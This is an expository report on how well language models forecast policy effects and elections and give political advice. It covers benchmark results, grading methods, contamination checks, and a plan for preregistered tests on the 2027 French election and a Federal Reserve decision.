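In the real world, randomised experiments come closest to showing what happens both with and without a policy. In the recession example, the misleading gap arose because governments adopted the policy mostly in weak economies. If a coin toss had decided, weak economies would have been equally common with and without the policy, and the risk of recession would have been 30% in both groups. Experiments randomly assign people, schools or villages in the same way. The difference between the groups is an estimate of the average effect, though it does not show what would have happened to any one person otherwise. The estimate is very unlikely to be in a model's training data before researchers publish it.

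A 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, described in *AI Forecasting*, applied this idea to a collection of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects in total. In a survey experiment, participants are randomly assigned to see different texts or questions. One group might read an argument for a policy before everyone gives an opinion on it. All 70 experiments were pre-registered, meaning that the researchers who ran them recorded their plans before collecting the data.

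Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each version, and took the difference between the average simulated answers as its prediction of the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, so memory of the results cannot explain most of the accuracy.

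A high correlation means that the model put the effects in roughly the right order, even if it got their sizes wrong. GPT-4's predicted effects were systematically too large. If three programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1. A ministry choosing among the three would pick the right one, but a ministry deciding whether to fund any of them could fund one that was not worth its cost. GPT-4 did less well on a second collection of very large studies, each comparing many treatments, where its correlations were about the same as those of expert forecasters.

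*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 119 experts at predicting the results of one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Field experiments are closer to government policy because they measure what people do in everyday life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 of them, with more errors on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers, the sort of text that models train on, so the models may have remembered many of the results.

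It is difficult to check afterwards whether a particular study was in a model's training data. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes an indirect check on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers showed the model papers that had appeared in *Science* and asked where to submit them. It never suggested *Science* unprompted, and when given a choice of four journals it picked *Science* 12% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is only weak evidence that the papers were not in the training data, because a model could easily have learned a study's finding without learning where it was published.

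### Economic trials released in 2026

The most thorough recent test, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), used only experiments that were registered in advance and whose results first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registered plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model saw the finished papers. The models being tested then read each plan and predicted the effects without web access.

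Vivalt expressed all effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people, so that effects on wages and test scores could be averaged together. If annual incomes in a town had a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be 1,000 dollars. The main measure of forecast accuracy is the average squared gap between the forecast and reported effects, with each paper counting equally.

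A published effect is an estimate, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss it by some amount. Vivalt corrects for this by taking the squared gap between the forecast and the estimate and subtracting the square of the estimate's standard error, which measures its expected random error. Suppose a model forecasts 0.10 and the paper reports 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08. The squared gap is 0.01. Chance in the experiment would typically account for 0.0064 of that, leaving 0.0036 as the forecast's own error. The result can be negative for a single effect, so the correction makes sense only as an average across effects.

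The table gives the errors for papers released from May 2026 on. The corrected figures cover 19 of the 21 papers, because the other two lack usable standard errors.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Corrected for chance in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
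| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect in the other papers, or 55% lower after the correction. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. But most effects in these trials are small, so even predicting the average gave a median error of only 0.082. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models performed too similarly to rank on 21 papers.

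The newer models also seem to have less trouble predicting the size of effects than GPT-4 did. For the three newest models, a line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal. The models also gave an 80% range for each effect, and about 80% of the results fell inside these ranges. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to be further off, so the width of a range can help an official decide whether a trial is still necessary.

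To guard against leaks, Vivalt searched for earlier reports of each experiment's findings and excluded papers whose results had come out before the test period. She also told the models to flag any result they remembered. They flagged some in the excluded papers, which shows that the check can work, and none in the papers she kept. Much of the average error comes from a few badly predicted papers, so removing a paper that a model had memorised but not flagged would change the average very little. Still, researchers often present findings at seminars long before a paper appears, and the tests begin right after the developers' stated cutoffs, without the margin of a few months that Paleka and colleagues recommend.

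The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but the main analysis used only 1,459, mostly because the others did not match a usable result in the finished papers. Researchers decide which results to report, and the ones they leave out may be harder to predict. The models also get a great deal of help from the registered plans, which can include pilot results and often state how large an effect the researchers designed the trial to detect. Forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer. The two simple rules in the table use none of this information, so forecasts by economists who had read the same plans would be a stricter baseline.

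### From an experiment to a policy

Some of these studies have the model predict an effect directly, while others have it simulate the participants' answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) criticises the usual argument for the second method, that the simulated answers look like real ones. Suppose real people rate a policy at 50 out of 100, and at 55 after reading an argument for it. A model that simulates ratings of 51 and 51 is at most four points off but shows no effect, while one that simulates 40 and 45 is ten points off both times but gets the five-point effect exactly right.

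The paper finds this problem in data from real cross-national experiments. Methods with similar errors in predicting individual answers had widely different errors in estimating the treatment's effect. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the answers of untreated participants made the estimated effects less accurate. A campaign or ministry that had not yet tried out a message would have to choose its prompt this way, because it would only have data on untreated people. A simulated poll can therefore match current opinion on a tax without accurately predicting how an advertisement would change that opinion.

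Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns in a commentary on the GPT-4 study that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. A model may have learned from thousands of papers that reminders work a little and information campaigns hardly at all. That knowledge is valuable, but it will help less with a policy that nobody has tried. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* likewise lists poor performance in new settings among the limits of simulated participants.

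*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated participants unreliable substitutes for people and proposes a safer use, which is to supplement a real experiment with the model's predictions. The model predicts each participant's outcome from information collected before the treatment, and the researchers use these predictions to account for some of the differences between people. Good predictions make the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise, and bad ones do little harm because the treatment was still assigned at random. However, if the model had access to the experiment's results, adjusting for its predictions could remove part of the effect from the estimate.

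A model that perfectly predicts the result of a trial may still be wrong about the effect of a national policy. If 500 unemployed people get training, they may find jobs sooner than 500 who don't. If the government trains everyone, some will take jobs that others would have had, and the effect on total employment will be smaller. Some policies can't be tested in randomised trials. A central bank, for example, cannot set a different interest rate for a randomly chosen half of the country. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 used randomisation. The other two studied bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with US food assistance. Both compare changes over time in places with and without the policy, and assume that outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. If that assumption is wrong, a model could predict the policy's actual effect and still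 lose points for disagreeing with the study.

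## Tests of political analysis and advice that have no single right answer

A model can forecast well without offering any analysis that a politician could use. The *Financial Times*'s AI system matched the market on interest rates largely by reading market prices, so a finance minister who wanted to know what might change the central bank's mind would have learned little from it. Good analysis can also come with a forecast that scores badly. Suppose an adviser correctly predicts before coalition talks that a small party will insist on the housing ministry but give way on taxes, and puts the chance of a deal at 80%. The talks then collapse when a newspaper reveals that the party's leader took bribes. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than always saying 50%.

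Such bad luck would average out over hundreds of forecasts, but a government usually wants advice on one decision. To grade the advice itself, testers have to decide what counts as a good answer and who should judge it.

### Rubrics, blind comparisons and invented cases

A rubric is a list of criteria that experts write before they see the answers. A rubric for a memo on a rent freeze might include whether the memo names the law that would allow the freeze, estimates the effect on new building, and says who would lose. Graders tend to agree more on narrow questions like these than on an overall mark, but the total depends on how the items are weighted. Suppose a rubric has ten items of equal weight. A memo that misses only the fact that the city has no legal power to freeze rents scores 90%, even though the city couldn't use it. A more useful memo that gets the law right but leaves out three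 minor points scores 70%.

Rubrics can reveal weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

In a blind comparison, graders read one memo by a model and one by a person, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. This provides a human baseline, but graders can often guess which memo the model wrote. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. A grader who recognises the model's memo may favour or reject it for that reason alone. Testers should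 therefore ask graders to guess which memo the model wrote, and report separately the results of comparisons where the grader guessed wrong.

The choice of graders can reverse the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare literary passages by humans and AI models. When the models had only been prompted to imitate an author, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the other readers more often thought the AI passages were better written. Policy specialists and ministers might disagree about memos in the same way.

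Testers can also invent a country or a party, so that no training text contains the answer. But an invented case may resemble a real one, just as a real case may be recognisable after its names are masked. If a fictional republic has proportional representation, a large centre-right party, and a far-right party with which nobody will govern, a model may simply repeat claims about Germany from its training data. Testers can check for this by changing a rule that matters, for example by letting a government take office without a vote in parliament, and seeing whether the advice changes as it should. Invented cases also contain only what their author thought relevant. If an economist leaves the courts out of a fictional country, the test cannot show whether the model would have considered them.

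Having people grade long answers is expensive, so testers often use language models instead. The choice of grader can change the results considerably, as Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) show in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had models write contributions to a political talk show about eight constitutional values, such as freedom and equality. A language model and a smaller program trained on German parties' explanations of their positions each rated, from 0 to 1, how one-sidedly the texts favoured the value. DeepSeek R1 got 0.96 from the language model and 0.59 from the smaller program. Four of the ten models that the language model rated highest were among the ten that the smaller program rated lowest.

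AI graders may also overlook faults that would annoy a human reader. One measure of summaries in *MÖVE* has a model break each text into claims and check them against a reference summary. Six of the 39 tested models wrote summaries averaging more than three times the length of the reference, but padding had almost no effect on this score.

### What models know about German parties

Political advice needs to get the parties' positions right. Questions about those positions do have right answers, and *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), by the same researchers, reports how well models know them. The answers come from Wahl-O-Mat, a website that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs before elections. Parties say whether they agree, disagree or are neutral on 30 to 40 statements about current issues. Voters can respond to the same statements and see which parties match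 them best.

Dalerci and colleagues gave each of 39 models a statement, a party and an election year, and asked how the party had replied. The test covers 4,788 replies by 64 parties in the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini did best, with 67.1% correct. Always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%. European models did no better than American or Chinese ones.

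The parties' replies were public long before the test, so contamination is likely. Dalerci and colleagues built several private datasets for their other tasks to avoid this, but the party test uses the published replies. The modest scores don't rule out contamination, because a model may have been trained on a tiny party's reply from 2013 without retaining it.

GPT-4o Mini's stated cutoff is October 2023, so it may have read the replies from the first three elections but not those from 2025. A large drop in accuracy in 2025 would suggest that the model had been recalling replies, though new parties and issues could also cause one. However, Dalerci and colleagues report only one accuracy figure per model for all four elections.

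Contamination does not matter to a ministry that wants a chatbot to describe parties' past positions accurately, since the answers can come from memory. But it makes the score poor evidence that a model could work out how a party would respond to a new proposal. Wahl-O-Mat also covers state elections, so a tester could check this ability by giving the next set of statements to a model whose training cutoff predates the parties' replies.

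### Clear, vague and contradictory evidence

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) reduces models' reliance on memory by giving them the evidence. It uses 245 party positions from Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 German election and 240 from its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, for the Dutch election of the same year. Each position comes with the party's own explanation, which a language model rewrote as a passage of four to six sentences. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash then had to state the party's position briefly and cite the passage. The researchers repeated the questions with altered evidence. The table gives the average scores for Germany.

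| Evidence supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| One passage that states the position clearly | 97% |
| The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within a point of 97% |
| A passage giving the party the position of its most distant opponent | within a point of 97% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A passage rewritten to hide whether the party is for or against | 85% |
| The clear passage plus a conflicting one | 80% |

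The rubric has 13 yes-or-no questions, some of which apply only to certain kinds of evidence. They cover whether an answer represents the evidence accurately, whether it avoids praising, criticising or softening the party's position, and whether it is as certain as the evidence allows. Three smaller models from other companies answer the questions, and the majority decides. These judges only describe the answer, such as whether it takes a definite position. Fixed rules then turn the description into a pass or a fail, so a definite answer passes when the evidence is clear and fails when the evidence is vague.

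A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong on 10%. Peters and colleagues did not have people check the verdicts, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score (91.8%), just ahead of GPT-5.4 (91.3%), with Qwen3.6 Flash at 86.6%. The overall score is a geometric mean, which Peters and colleagues chose because it penalises a model for being weak under one kind of evidence. With scores this high, the geometric mean is only about 0.2 points below the ordinary mean for the averages in the table. The results for each kind of evidence are more informative.

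When given no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen almost always said that the evidence was missing, but then often answered from memory. In Germany, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. The rubric counts all answers from memory as failures because parties change their positions and a model's memory goes out of date. That standard is defensible, but the prompt only required models to say when they could not find the answer in the evidence, which Claude and Qwen almost always did. A voter might well prefer a correct answer with a warning to no answer.

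Vague evidence caused a more serious problem. Only 61% of the answers made clear that the passage left the position open, and about a quarter added claims the passage did not support. When two passages conflicted in the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in the first and ignored the second. The first passage usually gave the party's real position, so the models may have favored either the passage that came first or the one that matched what they had memorized. Swapping the order of the passages would distinguish these explanations. The pattern did not appear in the Dutch test, although the models ranked in the same order there.

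Scores differed little between parties when the evidence was clear (94–99% in Germany). When evidence was missing, the gaps grew, and Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others because it more often answered from memory. The models also softened the parties' language, especially that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" changed little when the evidence was clear, except that GPT-5.4 softened the language less.

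The softening is the least certain result. The judges agreed less about it than about any other question on impartiality, and the same judge model often gave a different verdict when it rated an answer again. The rewritten passages were also more emphatic than the originals, with more than twice as many words like "massive" and "never" per 100 words, so a model that toned a passage down may have ended up closer to what the party wrote. Peters and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much rewriting had lengthened a passage and whether the answer passed, but length is an imperfect measure of added emphasis.

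Rewriting can also add content. The Dutch Socialist Party had written three short sentences saying that demonstrating is a basic right and that the police may not arbitrarily record who attends. The rewritten passage has six sentences, and the last says the party fiercely opposes any form of surveillance that could restrict this right. The near-perfect scores with clear evidence should also be discounted somewhat, because every such passage opens by stating outright that the party supports or opposes the measure, which real manifestos rarely do.

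### Voting advice in Japan

Describing one party's position is easier than recommending a party. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested recommendations during the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, all with web search. Each request gave the voter's gender and region, stated whether they lived in a city, and asked the model to choose one of eleven parties. Most also gave the voter's view on their most important issue, such as "Article 9 should be protected" (Article 9 is the clause of the constitution that renounces war).

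The researchers submitted a set of 1,100 different profiles 33 times in all, across models and days. Of every 25 profiles, 24 included a left- or right-leaning position on one of twelve issues and one included no opinion. Comparing profiles with and without an opinion shows how much an opinion changes the advice. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model recommended the Japanese Communist Party.

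| Voter's view | Grok 4.1 Fast, web only | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politicians | +98 | +85 | +88 | +34 |
| Be cautious about an anti-espionage law | +91 | +67 | +85 | +57 |
| Keep Article 9 | +97 | +66 | +37 | +54 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +28 | +48 | +44 | +9 |
| End the consumption tax on food | −2 | −7 | +6 | +5 |

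Gender, by comparison, changed how often the models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party by at most seven percentage points. When the voter gave no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41–50% of cases, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini mostly declined to choose, so the models did not favour the left. Their tendency to recommend the Communists also depended on the issue, as the last row shows.

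No single recommendation in the first four rows is clearly wrong, because the Communist Party does hold these views. But Miyazaki and Hall compared the parties' published positions and found that for every left-leaning position the Communists took, at least one other party took the same one. This was usually the Social Democratic Party and often also the left-wing party Reiwa. If the models had matched voters to parties on policy alone and broken ties at random, they would have spread their recommendations among these parties. The prompt made the problem worse by allowing only one name, when a good adviser would have listed every party that fitted.

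Some of the advice on relations with China was wrong. GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists 60 points more often when voters wanted closer cooperation, but the party had neither agreed nor disagreed with strengthening ties in a newspaper's questionnaire. The Social Democrats and the centre-right Innovation party had agreed.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute this result to the material the models could find. The Communist Party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are free to read, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' software. The party's site was among those the models cited most. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news media and public relations, the models often classed *Akahata* as news. The researchers concede that this is not clearly an error, since *Akahata* looks and reads like a newspaper.

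The researchers' own data only partly fit this explanation. Grok's web-only version relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, far more than GPT-5 Mini did, yet it had some of the strongest shifts towards the Communists. In March 2026 the researchers tested newer models with and without web search. Across all left-leaning views, GPT-5.4's average shift was 56 points with search and 60 without, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 43 with search and 42 without. The pages these two models found therefore can't be the main cause of their shifts. The party's open archive may have influenced them through their training data, or the Communists may be the left-wing party that people write about most. The effect did weaken considerably without search for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

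The test also simplifies how voters decide. Few people choose a party on one issue, and a longer conversation about several issues might have led to more varied advice.

In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall proposes four principles that could serve as a rubric for political advice. An adviser should accept the user's stated values, check candidates' claims against their records, separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and admit what it does not know. Hall complains that current models repeat campaign material. In a summary of a congressional primary in Florida, GPT-5.4 reported that a candidate cared about affordability but did not check the candidate's votes or donors. That answer would score badly on Hall's principles but well on the rubric in *Polistemics*, which measures only whether a model represents the supplied evidence faithfully.

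### Whether AI help improves people's judgment

Officials and campaign staff will mostly use models as assistants, so how well a person does with a model matters more than how well the model does alone. In a 2024 experiment, Schoenegger and co-authors had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. Some people got a model told to reason like a superforecaster, and others got one told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24–28% more accurate than a control group, which had an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

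Oddly, deliberately bad advice helped about as much as good advice. People may have ignored the bad numbers and used the accompanying facts, or the conversation may have made them think longer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the experiment does not isolate the cause. The experiment also cannot show whether the chatbots would have done better alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) does make that comparison, though on general questions with two possible answers. People got 55% right unaided and 71% after talking to a model, while the model alone got 75%. On two-option questions,

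$$\text{joint accuracy} = \text{model's accuracy} + \text{errors corrected} - \text{right answers rejected},$$

where each term is a share of all questions. The participants therefore rejected right answers on about 4% more of the questions than they corrected. The model was from the GPT-3.5 generation. As models become more accurate, people have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject, so an official who overrules a strong model at random will do more harm than one who overruled a weak model.

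AI help could also make people's errors more alike. If every ministry asks the same few models, their forecasts may all be wrong at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus and found no sign that they had adopted the models' typical errors. But these forecasters are experienced and care about their record, and the study has no data on which of them used AI. It also compares only five broad categories of question, too few to rule out a modest effect. The paper recommends a trial that gives AI help to a random half of the forecasters.

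None of these experiments had people write a policy memo or advise on a decision. The Texas bets, in which two political scientists with AI tools made money, come closer to real political work, but they didn't test how the same two people would have done without the tools. A proper trial could give a random half of a group of policy analysts access to a model, have all of them write a memo on the same problem, and have graders mark the memos without knowing who had help. It should also include memos the model wrote alone, to show whether the analysts improved on its work.

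## Building a set of test cases for an election and a policy decision

Anyone who wants to test models on a coming election has to do most of the work before the vote. The French presidential election and a US Federal Reserve decision on interest rates, both in spring 2027, can serve as examples.

### Two events within a fortnight

France holds the first round of its presidential election on 18 April 2027 and, unless one candidate gets more than half the votes, a second on 2 May. The government has made both dates official, according to LCP's *Présidentielle 2027*. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is tentatively scheduled to meet between the two rounds, on 27–28 April (Federal Reserve, *Federal Open Market Committee announces its tentative meeting schedule for 2027*, 2025). It publishes its decision at 2 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day.

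Both events have a known date and an official source for the result, and current models have no training text from 2027. The two results are also largely unrelated, so a mistaken assumption about French voters won't distort the forecasts for both.

Neither result is obvious in early December 2026. In Harris Interactive's polls, former prime minister Édouard Philippe fell from 13–16% in late October to 6–8% in early December, while David Lisnard, the mayor of Cannes, rose from 7–8% to 16–18%. The Federal Reserve kept its rate at 3.75–4% in October. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, says inflation is too high and the committee is ready to act. Rate decisions become easier to predict as the meeting approaches, so it helps to collect forecasts about two weeks ahead.

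| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| March | Write the questions, once France's Constitutional Council has published the list of candidates |
| 2 April | Fix the questions, resolution rules, baselines and scoring plan |
| 12 April | Freeze the evidence, then collect and register all forecasts |
| 18 April | First round in France |
| 28 April | Federal Reserve decision |
| 2 May | Second round in France |
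| May | Resolve the questions, score the forecasts and publish |

As in ForecastBench, the ten days between fixing the questions and collecting the forecasts leave time to set up the survey of human forecasters.

### Questions and resolution rules

Waiting for the official list of candidates avoids questions about people who never stand. Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls, has appealed against a conviction for embezzlement, and France's highest appeal court should rule by early January. Several centre and right candidates may also withdraw in favour of one another.

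With six leading candidates, a basic set could have 16 questions:

- whether each of the six will finish first or second in the first round (six questions)
- whether each of the six will become president (six questions)
- whether first-round turnout will be higher than in 2022
- whether the leading candidate will get more than a third of the first-round vote
- whether the Federal Reserve will raise, keep or lower its rate
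- whether any member of the committee will vote against the decision

A rule for the presidency might read: "Yes if the Constitutional Council declares this candidate elected in the election that begins on 18 April 2027. Void if the Council postpones the first round." The second sentence is necessary because the constitution requires a postponement if a candidate dies before the first round.

The wording of a rule can matter more than the politics. The trading agent that Hall built for Free Systems estimated a higher chance than the market did that Donald Trump would add himself to Mount Rushmore, partly because the contract required only an executive order, not a finished sculpture.

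The Federal Reserve's calendar shows how a rule can go wrong. Suppose a tester had used the 2025 schedule to write a question for each of the eight meetings in 2027, including "Will the Federal Reserve leave interest rates unchanged at its October 2027 meeting?" In October 2026 Warsh announced that one of the 2027 meetings would deal only with strategy, with no vote on the rate and no policy statement expected. EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026) identifies it as the meeting of 26–27 October.

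The answer is now almost certainly "yes", because the committee does not plan to vote. A model that has read about the new calendar can answer 98%, while one that carefully weighs inflation against employment might answer 60% and get a much worse score. People could also argue about whether a committee that takes no vote has "left rates unchanged". The same question about December would be worse still, since Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting* (2026) reports that the committee has moved the year's last rate decision to November.

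A repaired version would be: "At the first meeting after 1 October 2027 at which it votes on the target range for the federal funds rate, will the committee keep the range that applied just before the meeting? The committee's policy statement settles the question. The question is void if the committee holds no such vote by 31 December 2027." It names the rate because the Federal Reserve sets several. It depends on a vote instead of a date, and it compares the new range with the one just before the meeting instead of with today's 3.75–4%, which may have changed by then. The April question needs the same wording. The Federal Reserve (2026) revised its 2027 calendar on 12 November, so the tester should recheck the April date before finalizing the questions.

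### Recording the model

For each forecast, the tester should save the model's exact version name, its release date and stated training cutoff, the full prompt, the settings, any tools the model could use, and the time of the request. Paleka and colleagues note in their paper on pitfalls that nearly all developers leave a version's weights unchanged after release, so the version name identifies the model. The tester should send the questions directly to the model, not to a chat product whose standing instructions may change.

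In a live test, the outcome is not in any model's training data, but the cutoff affects how much of the campaign is. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff does not include Raphaël Glucksmann's win in the Socialist primary in October, or Lisnard overtaking Philippe in the polls. With a January 2027 cutoff, it may include both. If the newer model does better without any documents, it may be because its training data includes more recent news, rather than because its judgment is better.

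The prompt must also give the current date. In the last days of 2025, Hall's agent estimated almost no chance that Tim Cook would step down as head of Apple before 2027, on the grounds that the year was nearly over. Hall fixed most such errors by stating the date in the prompt and reminding the model to use current information.

### Freezing the evidence and running three versions

On the morning of 12 April, the tester saves a fixed set of documents for each question: news articles, candidates' programmes and speeches, economic figures, polls, and market prices. The tester also records each document's web address and the time it was saved. The models may search this archive but not the web, so they all work from the same material.

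Every model then answers every question three times, in separate sessions:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No evidence | The question, the resolution rule and the date |
| News only | The same, plus the archive without polls, market prices or published forecasts |
| Everything | The same, plus the whole archive |

Removing the polls is better than telling the model to ignore them, since models do not reliably follow such instructions. This takes work because articles about a French campaign constantly mention the polls. The tester has to cut sentences with poll figures and words like "front-runner", and keep a record of every cut. For the Federal Reserve question, the tester should cut probabilities derived from futures prices and surveys of economists.

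Some clues will remain. An article about the televised debate of 4 December 2026 would list five participants, and a reader might wrongly take them for the main contenders. Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Lisnard, who were second and third in that week's polls, were not among them.

The differences between the versions show where a model's accuracy comes from. The Brier scores below are invented.

| Comparison | Scores | What the difference measures |
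|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies and no evidence | 0.21 and 0.20 | What the model knows from training |
| No evidence and news only | 0.20 and 0.17 | What it gains from current reporting |
| News only and everything | 0.17 and 0.11 | What it gains from polls and other people's forecasts |
| Market price and everything | 0.10 and 0.11 | What it adds to the price |

Judging by these scores, the model gets some of its accuracy from the news but most of it from polls and prices. If the tester ran only the last version, its score of 0.11 would look like considerable political skill.

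Of the three scores, the news-only score comes closest to measuring political reasoning, although it also depends on how much of the news was already in the model's training data. The gain from polls and prices mixes two effects, because a model still has to interpret a poll but can copy a price, which is already a forecast. An additional run with polls but no prices would separate them.

A model's answer is partly random, so each version needs several runs, perhaps five, and the tester can use the median answer as the forecast. The tester has to set the number of runs in the plan, because otherwise they could keep running the model until it gave a convenient answer.

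### Registering forecasts before the result

Readers need to be able to check that nobody changed the forecasts after the vote. The simplest way to allow this is to post them all on 12 April on a site that records the date and keeps old versions, such as the Open Science Framework's research registry.

If the forecasts have to stay private until the vote, the tester can post a hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the tester later publishes the file, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the one posted earlier. The file should also include a long random string, because otherwise someone could compute the hash of every likely forecast, such as each whole percentage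 from 0 to 100, until one matched.

The same registration should cover the questions, the rules, the archive and the scoring plan, because a tester who chooses the baseline or drops questions after seeing the results can make almost any model look good.

### Human forecasts on the same day

Comparing models with people is fair only if both forecast at the same time and with the same information. For this reason, Karger and colleagues gave people and models the same due date. In the French test, a panel of perhaps 20 people, including specialists in French politics and experienced forecasters, would receive the whole archive on 12 April and submit their probabilities that evening.

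People cannot do the other two versions properly. Anyone who follows French politics has already seen the polls and cannot unlearn them. People from other countries who have not followed the campaign could try the news-only version, but they would lack the models' background knowledge. The tester should therefore compare people and models mainly on the version that includes everything.

A panel's median has an advantage over any single forecast, so it is fairer to report the panel's median and the typical panel member's forecast separately, next to the model's median.

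### Consistency checks

Testers can learn something about a model's quality on 12 April itself by checking whether its forecasts are compatible with one another. According to Hall, the trading agent often made mistakes like giving one candidate a 40% chance and the only rival 70%. If the agent bought a contract on each candidate at those prices, 40 and 70 cents, it would spend $1.10 on a pair that pays $1 whoever wins, and the seller would make 10 cents without knowing anything about the election.

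Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score. They treat the model's probabilities as the prices of an automated market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could make there with certainty. If the model gives an event the probability $p$ and its opposite the probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

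The violation is zero when $p + q = 1$. For Hall's example, with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.7$, it is about 0.011. It is less than 10 cents because prices in this market move as the trader buys and sells. The paper counts a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about the violation from giving two rivals 50% and 60%. Smaller violations pass because even a good forecaster may answer 48% one time and 50% the next.

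The paper covers ten kinds of check. The table shows four of them, with examples from the French election. It also gives the correlation between the size of the violations and Brier scores across 12 to 14 forecasters, which the researchers built from 2024 language models. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | French example | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
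|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The chances that Le Pen wins and that she does not add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | Her chance of winning is no higher than her chance of finishing in the top two | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditions | Her chance of finishing in the top two, times her chance of winning if she does, equals her chance of doing both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
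| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditions was the best guide to accuracy. Suppose a model gives Le Pen a 90% chance of finishing in the top two and, if she does, a 50% chance of winning. It should then give her a 45% chance of doing both. If it answers 35% when asked separately, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The simple check on opposites, which would catch Hall's example, was a poor guide to accuracy on the questions from news.

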